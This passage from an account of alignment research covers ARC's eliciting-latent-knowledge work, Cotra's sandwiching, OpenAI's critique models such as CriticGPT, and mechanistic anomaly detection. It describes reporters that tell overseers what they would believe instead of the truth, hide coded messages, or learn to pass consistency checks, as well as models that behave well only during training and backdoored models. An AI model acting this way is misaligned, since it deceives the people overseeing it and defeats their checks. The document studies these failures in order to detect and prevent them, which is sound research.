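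People can follow a simple plan step by step, but they can judge a complicated one only by the camera footage. Such a plan might replace the diamond with a fake, or make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there. Christiano and colleagues thought it sensible to install more cameras, which would help. But a capable enough AI might find plans that fool all of them, and the owner would then have to keep adding sensors to guard against the AI running the security system.

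The predictor seems to have the missing information already, because forecasting what a hacked camera will show requires representing the hack in some way. ARC therefore proposed adding a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The owner could then reject any plan for which the reporter answers no, without understanding how the theft works.

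The obvious way to train a reporter is to use questions people can answer confidently. A weak AI runs the vault, so every theft and tampering attempt is easy to see. People label these cases, the reporter learns to match the labels, and the trainers hope it will also answer honestly in cases people can't understand.

### Two reporters with the same score

To look for a failure, Christiano and colleagues had to assume something about how the predictor works, so they supposed that it uses a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. One variable might record whether a robber has entered, and another whether the camera is working. The predictor fills in what it has seen and the planned actions, then calculates how likely each value of the remaining variables is. They assumed that people also reason with a Bayes net, but one with different variables.

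For example, a person may have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor may instead have a variable for what is at each point in space. A direct translator searches those points for the diamond and reports which of the person's categories its location falls into. A human simulator instead uses the predicted footage and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude, and reports that.

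| What happens | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator | Label in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays and the camera works | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A robber takes it after clumsy, visible tampering | No | No | No |
| A robber takes it after tampering nobody can detect | No | Yes | None that people can trust |

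The two reporters get the same score in training because no reliable label covers the last row, so training may not find the direct translator. If the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator reproduces them and scores higher than the direct translator. ARC mostly assumed perfect labels because even these did not solve the problem.

ARC also considered only clear failures. The question had to be about something concrete that people understand, the answer had to be plainly wrong, and the predictor had to know the correct answer. If the predictor forecasts the footage correctly because it expects a convincing fake, and it can use the word "diamond" as people do, then answering yes when asked whether the diamond is still there is a clear failure. ARC set aside puzzles such as whether a diamond is still the same one after someone replaces its atoms one at a time over many years. It called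 this restricted problem narrow ELK.

The rest of the report turns Christiano's method of failure stories into a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a possible world where that training produces a human simulator or something equally bad.

### Better labels, and the limits of amplification

One proposal is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool onlookers, and then label what really happened. A reporter that simulates an onlooker will sometimes be wrong on these examples, because the operator knows things the onlooker doesn't. Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while an onlooker checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing suspicious.

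The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough onlooker, who checks all one hundred. This reporter matches the operator's labels because humans can understand everything the operator did. It fails only when the AI uses something people don't know about, such as an effect in transistors that corrupts a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless.

The builder can then try to improve human understanding through amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling. Christiano and colleagues assumed that these methods would work. In their scenario, AI assistants run experiments, find arguments and describe the results as honestly as they can. With this help, a person can run the vault in cleverer ways and label cases that no unaided person could follow.

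ARC objects that the assistants may need more computation to teach people what the predictor has learned than the predictor needed to learn it. The predictor was trained by gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which makes many small adjustments to a network's numbers for as long as its predictions improve. None of these adjustments has to make sense to a person, whereas the assistants can add to human understanding only through steps that people can follow. As an illustration, ARC compares a future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does, which could plausibly take far more computation to train.

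To stay competitive, the method can use only a limited amount of computation, and the assistants may therefore fail to teach people something the predictor has learned. A reporter that simulates the best-informed person this much computation can produce will then match every label, including those the assistants helped with. If the AI later tampers with the camera in a way that even this person would not understand, the reporter will report that the diamond is safe.

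This story does not depend on a dishonest assistant or an obfuscated argument. ARC accepted that a builder could defeat it by showing that people with assistants can learn anything gradient descent can, with similar resources, but nobody had such an argument. Under the worst-case standard, a possible gap between what the two can learn was enough to reject amplification as a full solution. A researcher working to a standard of empirical adequacy would instead want to know how large the gap is for a particular model and whether anything dangerous ever falls within it.

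Imitative generalization might close the gap, but Christiano had already found that the model that predicts best may have no variable for "diamond". ARC compared using such a model to receiving the source code of the universe from aliens who were simulating it. People might recognise the right translation of the code into everyday terms once they saw it, but ARC wanted a procedure that would recognise the right translation for any such code. ARC called finding this translation "ontology identification", where an ontology is the set of concepts a model uses to describe the world.

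### Penalties on the reporter

If labels can't separate the two reporters, training might still favour the honest one by looking at how each works. The trainers add a penalty to the usual error:

total loss = error on labelled questions + λ × penalty,

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. When both reporters answer every training question correctly, the one with the smaller penalty wins.

Penalising complexity can fail to favour the direct translator over the human simulator. The penalty is a natural choice because the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones. However, the dictionary can grow with the predictor, and the model of human reasoning does not. Christiano and colleagues worked this out for the Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die depending on how many live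 neighbours they have. They imagined inhabitants who see only the number of live cells in large blocks and who think in terms of objects that drift or flicker. A translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each object, so it grows in proportion to the number of cells. The inhabitants' rules for how objects behave grow more slowly, so the human simulator is the simpler program once the objects are large enough.

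Penalising computation time looks better, because the translator can reuse the predictor's calculations, while the simulator has to infer causes from the footage. But if the predictor has ten trillion variables, even looking up an answer may be slow, and the simulator will be faster unless the training questions require hard reasoning about causes. Very hard questions don't necessarily help, since neither reporter may be able to decode an encrypted message, for example. ARC thought this approach was much more promising than the earlier ones, and could not rule out that a clever set of questions would make honesty the faster strategy.

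Another penalty depends on when the reporter can answer. Suppose a robber takes the diamond behind a fake screen that later rips. The direct translator can answer once the predictor has computed that the robber takes the diamond. The simulator cannot answer until the predictor has also computed whether the screen will rip, because that determines what a person will believe. Penalising reliance on these later calculations should therefore favour honesty. The breaker responds with a case in which the robber hacks the camera first and decides afterwards whether to steal. What people will believe is then settled before the diamond's fate, so a reporter that predicts their belief can answer sooner than one that reports what happens to the diamond.

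People can also compare a reporter's answers across many cases. In one of the report's examples, a harmless-looking action, X, is really a step towards hacking the camera. After X, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and 1% to a successful defence of the diamond, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. A person who does not know the purpose of X would assign 1% to each. The human simulator takes the predicted footage from the predictor and explains it as that person would, attributing half of the safe-looking cases to tampering and half to a successful defence. It therefore reports each about 25% of the time but almost never both together, because either one is enough to explain the footage. If the two reports were independent, they would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator's answers do not have this pattern, so penalising it would favour the translator.

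A bad reporter could learn which checks people make and adjust its answers to pass them. It would need to know where people's expectations are wrong. Running an enormous predictor many times to find out would be slow, but a model only twice as large as the human one might reveal the same mistakes with much less computation. ARC called its general case against consistency checks "very far from watertight" and thought some check might still make cheating harder than honesty.

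Christiano and colleagues still thought these methods could be useful. If given a powerful AI with little time to prepare, they would train many reporters with different data and different penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if any reporter reported tampering. They would also push debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling as far as they could. They thought this might plausibly work in straightforward cases, but would almost certainly fail for large models that learn to run their own search or learning internally.

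### The prize

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then invited the public to take the builder's role. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that survived every counterexample ARC had described so far. An entry could win without solving ELK, and ARC said that a major purpose of the prizes was to support people while they learned the problem. ARC warned in the rules that better data alone would probably not be enough, because a solution probably had to take account of the model's internal structure as well as its behaviour.

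The first round of the contest covered 30 proposals from 25 people. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, eight people shared $70,000, and Holden Karnofsky would have received another $15,000 if he had not been on ARC's board. By the time the contest closed in February 2022, ARC had received 197 proposals. It awarded $274,000 in total, through 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000.

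The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* grouped about 90% of the entries into families and gave a counterexample for each family.

| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward the reporter if its answers help a second AI, for example to guess the predictor's internal state | The reporter can hide a code in its answers to questions people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon |
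| Penalise the reporter if its answers jump when the predictor's state changes slightly | If the predictor stores facts as sentences, adding "not" is a small change, and honest answers jump too |
| Limit how much of the predictor's state the reporter may read | It may take less information to tell what people will believe than to tell what is true |
| Compress the predictor's state, keeping only enough to answer questions | The most compact summary may record what a person would conclude |
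| Change the predictor's state until the reporter gives a different answer, then check whether its other answers change sensibly | The reporter can read the change as a coded instruction and invent a story to match |

Another family of proposals resembled a common view among machine-learning researchers, that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because each later update is small. Trainers would build a series of slightly more capable predictors, each with its own reporter, and penalise only the difference between one reporter and the next. ARC replied that a predictor might acquire a new way of modelling the world that at first had little influence on its predictions. The direct translator would have to learn to translate this new part from scratch, and simulating people's conclusions for it could be a smaller change.

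ARC was surprised by the number and quality of the entries, and several contained tricks or counterexamples it had not seen. It mainly concluded that most entrants had explored ideas it had already considered, and that they had converged more than it expected. This is some evidence that the straightforward ideas had run out, though the entrants had all started from the same report and list of counterexamples. The counterexamples also varied in strength. ARC was not sure that a reporter could carry out the trick in the compression row with a realistic amount of computation, and it thought that compression did make it harder for a bad reporter to succeed.

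### Objections

The failure stories depend on a mismatch between the AI's concepts and ours, and real networks may use human concepts. If a single neuron tracked whether the diamond was in the room, people could find it and read it, or a penalty on complexity would lead the reporter to use it. Christiano and colleagues considered this possible, but noted that researchers could recognise only some of the structures inside large language models, and that models might become harder to understand as they surpassed human abilities. They also thought a training method that worked on messy real networks should not fail on something as simple as a Bayes net.

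Experiments can test part of this. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) looked for correct answers inside models trained to give wrong ones. But finding concepts that are easy to read in today's models does not settle ARC's hardest case, in which the translation is more complicated than the predictor.

Developers could also force the predictor to use human concepts from the start. A commenter on *Prizes for ELK proposals* objected that the best predictor might be incomprehensible, so anyone who accepted this restriction could lose to someone who did not. They conceded that the approach might work in practice if the loss was small and developers coordinated, but added that "ARC isn't looking for a solution of that form".

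The problem may also have no solution as ARC posed it. Christiano put the chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case at perhaps 50%, with a 25% chance of major progress within a year. The report did not define what it means for a model to "know" something. Christiano and colleagues argued that this did not matter yet, because in every existing counterexample the predictor plainly knew better. They would count it as significant progress if researchers ever reached a case where the predictor's knowledge was debatable. They also thought that experimenters would learn even from an unsuccessful search for a solution what to measure and how far to trust debate or recursive reward modelling.

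Others thought a less ambitious approach would be enough, in which people use debate and similar methods to train AIs that are not yet superhuman, then have those AIs work on alignment. ARC agreed that this might work but did not want to depend on it, especially if AI progress was fast or people failed to coordinate.

ARC had itself narrowed the questions a reporter must answer. The reporter only has to answer questions such as whether people in a future are really alive and well and whether the cameras are really working, not whether that future is good. If AI can keep people safe while they grow wiser, they can decide the harder questions later. Narrow ELK would still not detect a ten-second advertisement so well designed that, five years on, the viewer wants to devote their life to making paperclips. ARC hoped to deal with this by comparing many possible futures in which the viewer sees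 different advertisements. If only this advertisement would make the viewer care about paperclips, something has probably gone wrong. ARC admitted that making this precise would take much more work.

In *Is ELK enough?* (2022), a write-up of joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, adamShimi argued that even a direct translator might not be enough. For some reasonable predictor designs, the translator would report that the diamond was in the vault regardless of where it was, even though the plan contained all the information needed to find it. ELK is meant to recover only the predictor's latent knowledge, and a predictor trained to forecast footage may not need to compute where the diamond is.

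### From reporters to reasons

The penalties on size and speed rely on features that usually distinguish an honest reporter from a dishonest one. To defeat them, the breaker only has to imagine a world in which the dishonest reporter is smaller or faster. Consistency checks are harder to defeat, but a bad reporter may be able to pass those too.

At the end of 2021, Christiano and colleagues were most excited about asking why a reporter's answers were consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to be there after eleven. A direct translator's answers fit this expectation because something inside the predictor links the diamond's position at the two times, while a human simulator's answers fit it because the simulator searches for a story that a person would find coherent. If training could take this reason into account, it could distinguish the two reporters even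 when their answers were identical.

To use this idea, ARC needed to define what counts as a reason. Running a network on many inputs can show that its answers are consistent, but not why. A better explanation might be that one neuron represents the diamond at ten minutes, another represents it at eleven, and the two are strongly connected. ARC offered several rough definitions in the report but admitted that it did not have a good one. Designing better reporters would not provide one, because the same difficulty would arise for any reporter whose answers looked right.

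The Alignment Research Center's next major paper, *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), addressed the more basic question of how to reason about a calculation without proving the result or running the calculation many times. The center described this as an open problem "currently central" to its approach to eliciting latent knowledge.

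## The case for experiments on existing models, and OpenAI's work on critiques, 2021 to 2024

In March 2021, nine months before she and two co-authors published the report on eliciting latent knowledge, Ajeya Cotra wrote an essay arguing for a quite different kind of research, which she called aligning narrowly superhuman models. Researchers would take an existing model, find a task where it seems to know more than some group of people, and work out how those people could get it to use that knowledge for them. Cotra was giving her own view, and her employer, Open Philanthropy, had not decided whether to fund such work.

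Cotra's main example was medical advice. The training data for OpenAI's language model GPT-3 included a vast amount about symptoms and remedies, and Cotra suspected the model could give better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But OpenAI had trained it to continue text from the internet, so if someone described a rash, it might answer as a random internet user would. Its supervisors had to get the best advice out of it and tell whether they had succeeded, despite having less medical knowledge than the model.

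Cotra wanted tasks with no simple score, such as giving good medical advice. Go did not qualify. DeepMind's Go programs make moves that top players might not recognise as good, but winning and losing provide all the training signal the programs need.

### Sandwiching

Cotra proposed testing such methods by "sandwiching" a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at the task and one more capable. The researchers then try to help the less capable group train the model as well as the more capable group could. This requires supervisors who know less than the model and cannot judge its work unaided, and a check that the researchers trust, usually from experts. The experts may score the result but must not take part in the training. One commenter thought readers would overlook this condition, and Cotra agreed that she should have stressed it.

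For medical advice, the researchers would first have doctors train one copy of the model, to find out how good its advice can be. They would then train another copy using only feedback from people with no medical knowledge, who might prefer a confident, reassuring answer to a correct one. Suppose doctors approve of 85% of the first copy's answers and 60% of the second's. The researchers could then help the laypeople, for example by giving them a model that explains medical terms or finds and summarises relevant studies, or by splitting each question among several people. If a third copy trained with this help scored 80%, the help would have closed four-fifths of the gap.

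Another researcher pointed out in a follow-up post that the gap has to exist. If ordinary feedback from laypeople already gives good results, a cleverer method has nothing to improve. The shortfall should also come from the feedback rather than from the model's lack of ability. Otherwise, the researchers could fix it with a bigger model and would learn little about supervision.

Cotra also suggested translation, with supervisors who knew only one of the two languages. Christiano and Shah had discussed the same case as a reason to think iterated amplification would fail, but Cotra treated it as an experiment someone could run.

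### Arguments for and against practising on current models

Cotra's broadest argument was that engineers usually make progress by building and improving prototypes. Any method based on human feedback depends on details such as how to choose and train judges, word questions and combine answers, which people learn by doing. Researchers could also test theorists' proposals, including amplification, and suggest changes. She thought theorists were mostly looking for a single method that would work under the worst assumptions, and that such a method might not exist even if a different method would work given how models really learn.

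She also thought many more people could do this work. A good software engineer might retrain in six to twelve months and contribute to a project under an experienced lead, whereas theoretical work needed a kind of taste that was hard to define or teach.

Cotra conceded that none of her proposed projects was designed to catch a capable model that behaves well during training because it knows it is being trained, then stops once it is free to act. But she expected milder forms of deception to appear first, in models too weak to cause a catastrophe, where researchers could study them. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warned that methods that work on weak models might fail once a model learns to manipulate people.

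One objection was that the work might happen anyway, because companies already had a commercial reason to make models useful. Cotra replied that a company would pick easy tasks and hire the best supervisors it could find, while sandwiching deliberately uses worse ones. Another worry was that impressive results would attract money to AI in general. She estimated that AI as a whole received about a hundred times as much funding as this kind of alignment work, so a dollar spent on alignment would have to attract about $100 of other investment to speed up AI by the same proportion as alignment. She thought this unlikely, but admitted that striking demonstrations attract more investment than essays do.

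The commenter who had stressed keeping experts out of training thought there was an 80% chance that nobody would solve the sandwiching problem in a general way without major conceptual progress. A business owner who knows no law and a lawyer who doesn't know the business face much the same problem when they draft a contract. After centuries of practice, such pairs still tend to do worse than an owner who knows the law. The commenter expected the most impressive-looking results to come from projects that avoided the hard part. Cotra thought people had put too little effort into the problem to know how hard it was, and that failed attempts might lead to the missing ideas.

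### Summarising whole books

OpenAI was already doing related work. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 to summarise novels averaging more than 100,000 words. Christiano and Leike managed the team. The researchers estimated that each example would have cost over fifty times as much if people had read the whole book before writing or judging a summary.

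The researchers cut each book into short passages and had the model summarise each one. They then joined several summaries and had the model summarise the result, repeating this until one summary remained. Each step made the text five to ten times shorter. At ten times, three steps would reduce 100,000 words to 100. The model also saw earlier summaries from the same level, so it had some idea of what had already happened. People first wrote example summaries for it to imitate, then compared pairs of its summaries, as in RLHF. They judged each summary only against the text it was made from, which at the higher levels consisted of other summaries.

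Wu and colleagues described this as a form of amplification, since the model's work on small pieces helps people supervise it on larger ones. Unlike in the 2018 experiments, people did the supervising and the task was in ordinary language. But the team divided the books by a fixed rule, so the experiment still could not show whether people can break up tasks that have no obvious parts. The team also did not carry out the distillation step of training a single model to go straight from a book to its summary.

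For the final test, two people read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. Some human summaries received the same scores, but on average the model did much worse than people.

Whole-book summaries scored lower than the model's work on any single step because mistakes built up from level to level. Leike and colleagues had asked in 2018 whether errors would grow or shrink along a chain of assistants, and here they grew. Training on all the levels also did no better than training on one early section of each book's tree, and the last model the team trained on all the levels was worse than the one before.

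Splitting the book into pieces itself caused some errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model, seeing only that passage, reported a proposal of marriage. A clue in a mystery novel may look too minor to include until the last chapter, and slowly building resentment may never be important enough in any one chapter to reach the final summary. Summarizing each piece more carefully would not fix these errors, because the information needed to judge a piece is elsewhere in the book.

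### Training a model to criticise its own answers

OpenAI next tried giving the human evaluator a list of possible flaws. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to answer questions about a text and to write critiques of the answers. In one example, the model described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the answer should have mentioned that the kingdom was in a video game. The same model learned both tasks from human examples, so it could draw on the same knowledge for both.

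The researchers then asked people to find as many flaws as they could in summaries. Some worked alone, and others saw eight critiques written by the model, which they could use, edit or ignore. The summaries came from the model, from people doing their best, and from people trying to mislead the reader with a hard-to-spot flaw.

People with help found about 50% more flaws. When they worked alone, they found something wrong with 54% of the model's summaries and rated them 5.6 out of 7 on average. With help, they found something wrong with 78%, and the average rating fell to 4.9. Most of the extra flaws were minor, although people found more serious ones too.

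The deliberately misleading summaries give better evidence than these figures, which could mean only that people accept whatever criticism they are shown. The writers of those summaries knew where the flaw was, and people with help found it 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people without help. The researchers also judged 71% of the critiques from the assisted group to be valid and 73% of those from the unassisted group, so the help had not led people to accept many more invalid critiques. People still rated the model's critiques as helpful much less often than those written by other people.

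Critiques are a lasting solution only if they improve as fast as the answers they criticise. More capable models wrote answers that people faulted about 20% less often than those of the smallest model, but they improved even faster at finding flaws in their own answers. Saunders and colleagues did not claim this would always hold, and thought it might change if models learned both skills through reinforcement learning.

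### What a model knows and what it can explain

A model might recognise that an answer is bad but fail to explain why. To look for this, Saunders and colleagues compared a model's ability to generate answers, discriminate between good and bad ones, and critique them. They measured each ability by the quality of the answers it produced. For generation, they took a single answer. For discrimination, the model wrote two answers and picked the one it rated less likely to be flawed. For critiquing, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person judged how serious each criticism was, and the answer with the less serious flaw was chosen.

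| Comparison | What a gap would mean for oversight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminating against generating | If discriminating scores higher, the model can tell that some of its own answers are poor, and developers can use this to select better ones | Discriminating scored higher wherever the model could do the task at all |
| Critiquing against generating | If critiquing scores higher, critiques help people choose better answers. If it scores lower, the model can write good answers but can't show people what is wrong with bad ones, so training may reward answers that only look good | Critiquing scored higher wherever the model could do the task at all |
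| Discriminating against critiquing | If discriminating scores higher, the model notices flaws that it does not explain to people | Discriminating scored higher on summaries and a logic puzzle, and lower on addition and a reading test |

The last comparison matters most for oversight, because if a model could explain every flaw it detected, people could catch any misleading answer that the model could catch. On summaries, the gap between detecting flaws and explaining them appeared at every model size and showed no sign of closing as models grew. On addition and reading, a hand-written program checked each critique, which gave critiquing help that discriminating did not have, so those results do not show that models can explain flaws they cannot detect.

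This gap is close to the problem ARC had set out six months earlier, and Saunders and colleagues cited ARC's report. They acknowledged that their approach doesn't address answers whose flaws the model can't put into words, which "may be a core difficulty of the alignment problem". Their measurement also covers only part of ARC's problem, because they trained the discriminator on human judgements, so its scores would also miss any flaw that no person would ever recognise. However, if no programmer knows about a kind of security hole, programmers' labels can't teach a model to avoid it, but a model's critique might still point it out in a way that programmers can confirm.

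People can also easily judge summaries of short texts. The task took them up to about ten minutes, so help could make little difference. In Cotra's terms, the supervisors could have done the job alone if they had taken more care, and only the misleading summaries provided a trusted check. Anthropic ran a sandwiching experiment later in 2022.

### OpenAI's plan for alignment

OpenAI published the reasoning behind this work in August 2022. *Our approach to alignment research* described an "iterative, empirical approach", in which the company would try to align highly capable systems and learn from what worked and what didn't. According to the fuller text in *OpenAI's alignment plans*, the main goal was to push existing ideas as far as possible and document how they succeed or why they fail. This is a clear statement of empirical adequacy, since OpenAI wanted to find out where each idea failed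 in practice.

The plan had three parts: training AI with human feedback, training AI to help people evaluate other AI, and training AI to do alignment research. The third part allowed OpenAI to aim for less than a complete solution. It wanted a system aligned well enough to "help us solve all other alignment problems", and human researchers would gradually move from producing research to reviewing AI's work. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) called this a more modest goal, because the system only has to be capable enough to make more progress on alignment than people can. This was a more specific version of the minimal viable product he had asked for in 2018.

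Leike's argument depends on research being easier to judge than to produce. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that evaluation is easier than generation for many important tasks, "including alignment research". This is plausible for an experiment that someone can repeat, but less so for a long theoretical argument, which may be obfuscated. Saunders and colleagues also gave an example in which asking for help becomes circular. An evaluator judging a climate policy may need answers to hard economic questions, which may depend on climate forecasts.

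The plan could also worsen the problem it was meant to solve by speeding up AI development. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* quotes a post from March 2022 in which Leike conceded that a system able to help with alignment might be very similar to one that "accelerates AI progress faster than alignment progress". Most empirical alignment research resembles ordinary machine-learning research, so AI may already be doing the ordinary kind by the time it can help with alignment. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares disagreed with the plan but praised OpenAI for publishing one, and urged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same.

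Researchers who iterate on current models learn only about failures those models can produce. Leike later acknowledged this limit, telling Transformer for its article *No, alignment isn't solved* that researchers were "still doing alignment 'on easy mode'" because models were not yet really superhuman.

### Critics for real code

In OpenAI's next critique experiment, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a model called CriticGPT to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. They belonged to OpenAI's Superalignment team, which Leike managed until he left the company. They chose code partly because OpenAI expected an AI alignment researcher to write a lot of it, and partly because people can usually agree on whether a bug is real.

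In one example, a program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's location started with those characters, so a file in a folder called "/safedir2" would pass too. CriticGPT pointed this out and suggested a safer check. It also criticized other parts of the program and exaggerated how serious those problems were.

To get code with known mistakes for training a critic, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT through RLHF. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could much more easily tell a good critique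 from one that only sounded good. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse.

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on inserted bugs and on natural ones, which ChatGPT had made and a contractor had already caught. For comparison, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience wrote their own critiques, spending about fifty minutes on each.

On the inserted bugs, other contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than the human critics did, and ordinary ChatGPT also caught more than they did. On natural bugs, the raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to a contractor's 63% of the time, and preferred critiques from a contractor using CriticGPT to those from a contractor without it 60% of the time. The natural bugs were less serious and easier to spot. A person had already found every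 one of them, so researchers could not use them to measure how well a critic finds mistakes that people miss.

The researchers came closer to testing this with ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT claimed to find a problem, a second person read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers marked down only 6% of such answers by a similar amount. The comparison is loose because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT claimed to find a problem.

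CriticGPT also invented bugs. Critiques that listed more problems were more likely to include the real one, but also more likely to include a false or trivial one. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 versions of a critique and choosing one using a score that gave more or less credit for length. They did not know which balance would be best for training, because testing this would have meant repeating the training process at each setting.

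Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique often deleted some of its comments and less often added their own. The edited critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than critiques by contractors working alone. At the same level of completeness, teams of a contractor and CriticGPT made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone did at any setting.

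McAleese and colleagues also returned to the gap between what a model recognises and what it explains. They trained separate models, called discriminators, to tell whether someone had inserted a bug. In the tenth of cases where the best discriminator was most confidently wrong, the critics still found the bug about 54% of the time. A discriminator's score is therefore a poor measure of everything a model knows, which makes the gaps measured in 2022 harder to interpret. The researchers left the question for later work.

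The team did not test whether a model trained with critics' help ends up writing better code. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training data, but warned that critics could introduce consistent biases. The programs were short, and the team did not study bugs spread across many parts of a program.

The researchers directly measured whether critiques helped people make the right choice, and the result was mostly negative. For each of a set of difficult programming competition problems, they generated solutions with ChatGPT until they had one that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors had twenty minutes to pick the correct one and could not run the code. Critiques from an early CriticGPT did not significantly help them. McAleese and colleagues suspected that this was because finding the solutions had taken many attempts, while the critic had only one attempt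 at each critique. ARC had raised a similar worry in 2021 about how much computation assistants would need. Giving the critic more computation might have solved the problem, but the team did not study this in any depth.

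## From latent knowledge to heuristic explanations, 2022 to 2024

In 2022, ARC began working on how to state the reason for a network's behaviour precisely enough for a computer to tell when that reason had changed. It needed this to distinguish an honest reporter from a dishonest one that gives the same answers.

### Behaving well for a different reason

Christiano explained the approach in November 2022, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Developers start with many cases in which a diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault. They work out why the model predicts a picture of a diamond in these cases. The reason might be that the model represents light bouncing off an object that stays put. Later, the model evaluates a plan in which a robber feeds the camera old footage. It again predicts a picture of a diamond, but the usual reason no longer explains the prediction,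 so the developers reject the plan.

ARC called this mechanistic anomaly detection. Ordinary anomaly detection flags unusual inputs, such as a card payment from a country the customer has never visited. Mechanistic anomaly detection flags unusual processing inside the model, so it can flag an ordinary-looking input and pass a strange one that the model handles in the usual way.

Christiano hoped that the method would also catch a model that behaves well only during training. Such a model might predict videos accurately because it thinks its survival depends on doing so, then give false predictions once it is in use. During training, its predictions vary because its beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to be honest stays fixed. Once it is in use, they vary with its strategy. If a detector flagged this change, developers could shut the model down and retrain it on the flagged case.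 Christiano admitted that this might not be enough if even a brief shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or if people could not judge the case.

He suggested practising on backdoors. Someone trains a model to behave normally unless its input contains a secret trigger, and the detector has to recognise when an output comes from the backdoor. Researchers know which outputs do, and they can make the test harder by letting the attacker choose the backdoor after the defender has committed to a detector. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) later reported a similar test on the kind of model that Mallen and colleagues had trained to give wrong answers. The detectors did well on some tasks, but none did well on all. The detectors looked for internal activity that differed from the usual pattern without first explaining that pattern, so the result is only indirect evidence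 about ARC's version.

ARC's version needed a definition of an explanation, a way to check whether an explanation covers a new case, and a way to find explanations for large networks. Christiano thought there was a good chance that finding these explanations would be impossible under any plan.

### The presumption of independence

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) tried to define heuristic arguments formally, starting from the way mathematicians make educated guesses about statements they can't prove. A valid proof settles whether a statement is true, while a heuristic argument supports an estimate that a later argument can overturn. They wanted a program, which they called a heuristic estimator, that takes any number of arguments and always returns a best guess, whereas a program that checks proofs returns "true", "false" or nothing.

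The guesses come from one rule. If nobody knows of a connection between two events, the estimator presumes that they are independent and multiplies their probabilities. For example, about one number in nine near 10,000 is prime, so the rule suggests that for about one number in 81, both it and the number two above it are prime. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs, called twin primes, but the rule predicts that there are.

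New arguments then revise the estimate. If a number above 2 is prime, it is odd, so the number two more than it is also odd and twice as likely to be prime. Other known connections lower the estimate, and the net result is about 30% higher than the first guess. A new argument can also overturn a prediction entirely. The same rule predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, until it takes into account that one number in every such pair is even. The rule had given this false conclusion a probability of 100% because its probabilities allow for chance but not for structure that nobody has noticed.

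A reasonable argument can also make an estimate less accurate. Christiano and colleagues estimated the chance that two fourth powers add up to another fourth power. They started at 2.8%, then lowered the estimate to 2.3% after checking one small case and to 1.4% after noticing that any solution can be scaled up into others. They then raised it to 2.2% after considering how fourth powers are spaced and what remainders they leave when divided by 5. No solution exists, so these last two considerations moved the estimate away from the truth.

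A reader can work through the presumption by hand on a circuit with two gates and two inputs, x and y. Each input is 1 half the time. The first gate outputs 1 if x and y are both 1. The second outputs 1 if the first gate's output and x are both 1.

- The estimate for the first gate is ½ × ½ = ¼, which is correct.
- The estimate for the second gate is ¼ × ½ = ⅛, but the true figure is ¼.

The error comes from x, which feeds both gates. Whenever the first gate outputs 1, x is 1, so the second gate adds no further condition. An argument that points this out raises the estimator's answer to ¼. In a slightly larger circuit in the paper, a shared input leads to an estimate of 30/64, or about 47%, when the true figure is 25%.

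Running the small circuit on random inputs would also give an answer close to ¼. But sampling is infeasible for very rare events, since distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² takes about 2²⁵⁶ runs. Sampling also doesn't give the reason ARC was looking for.

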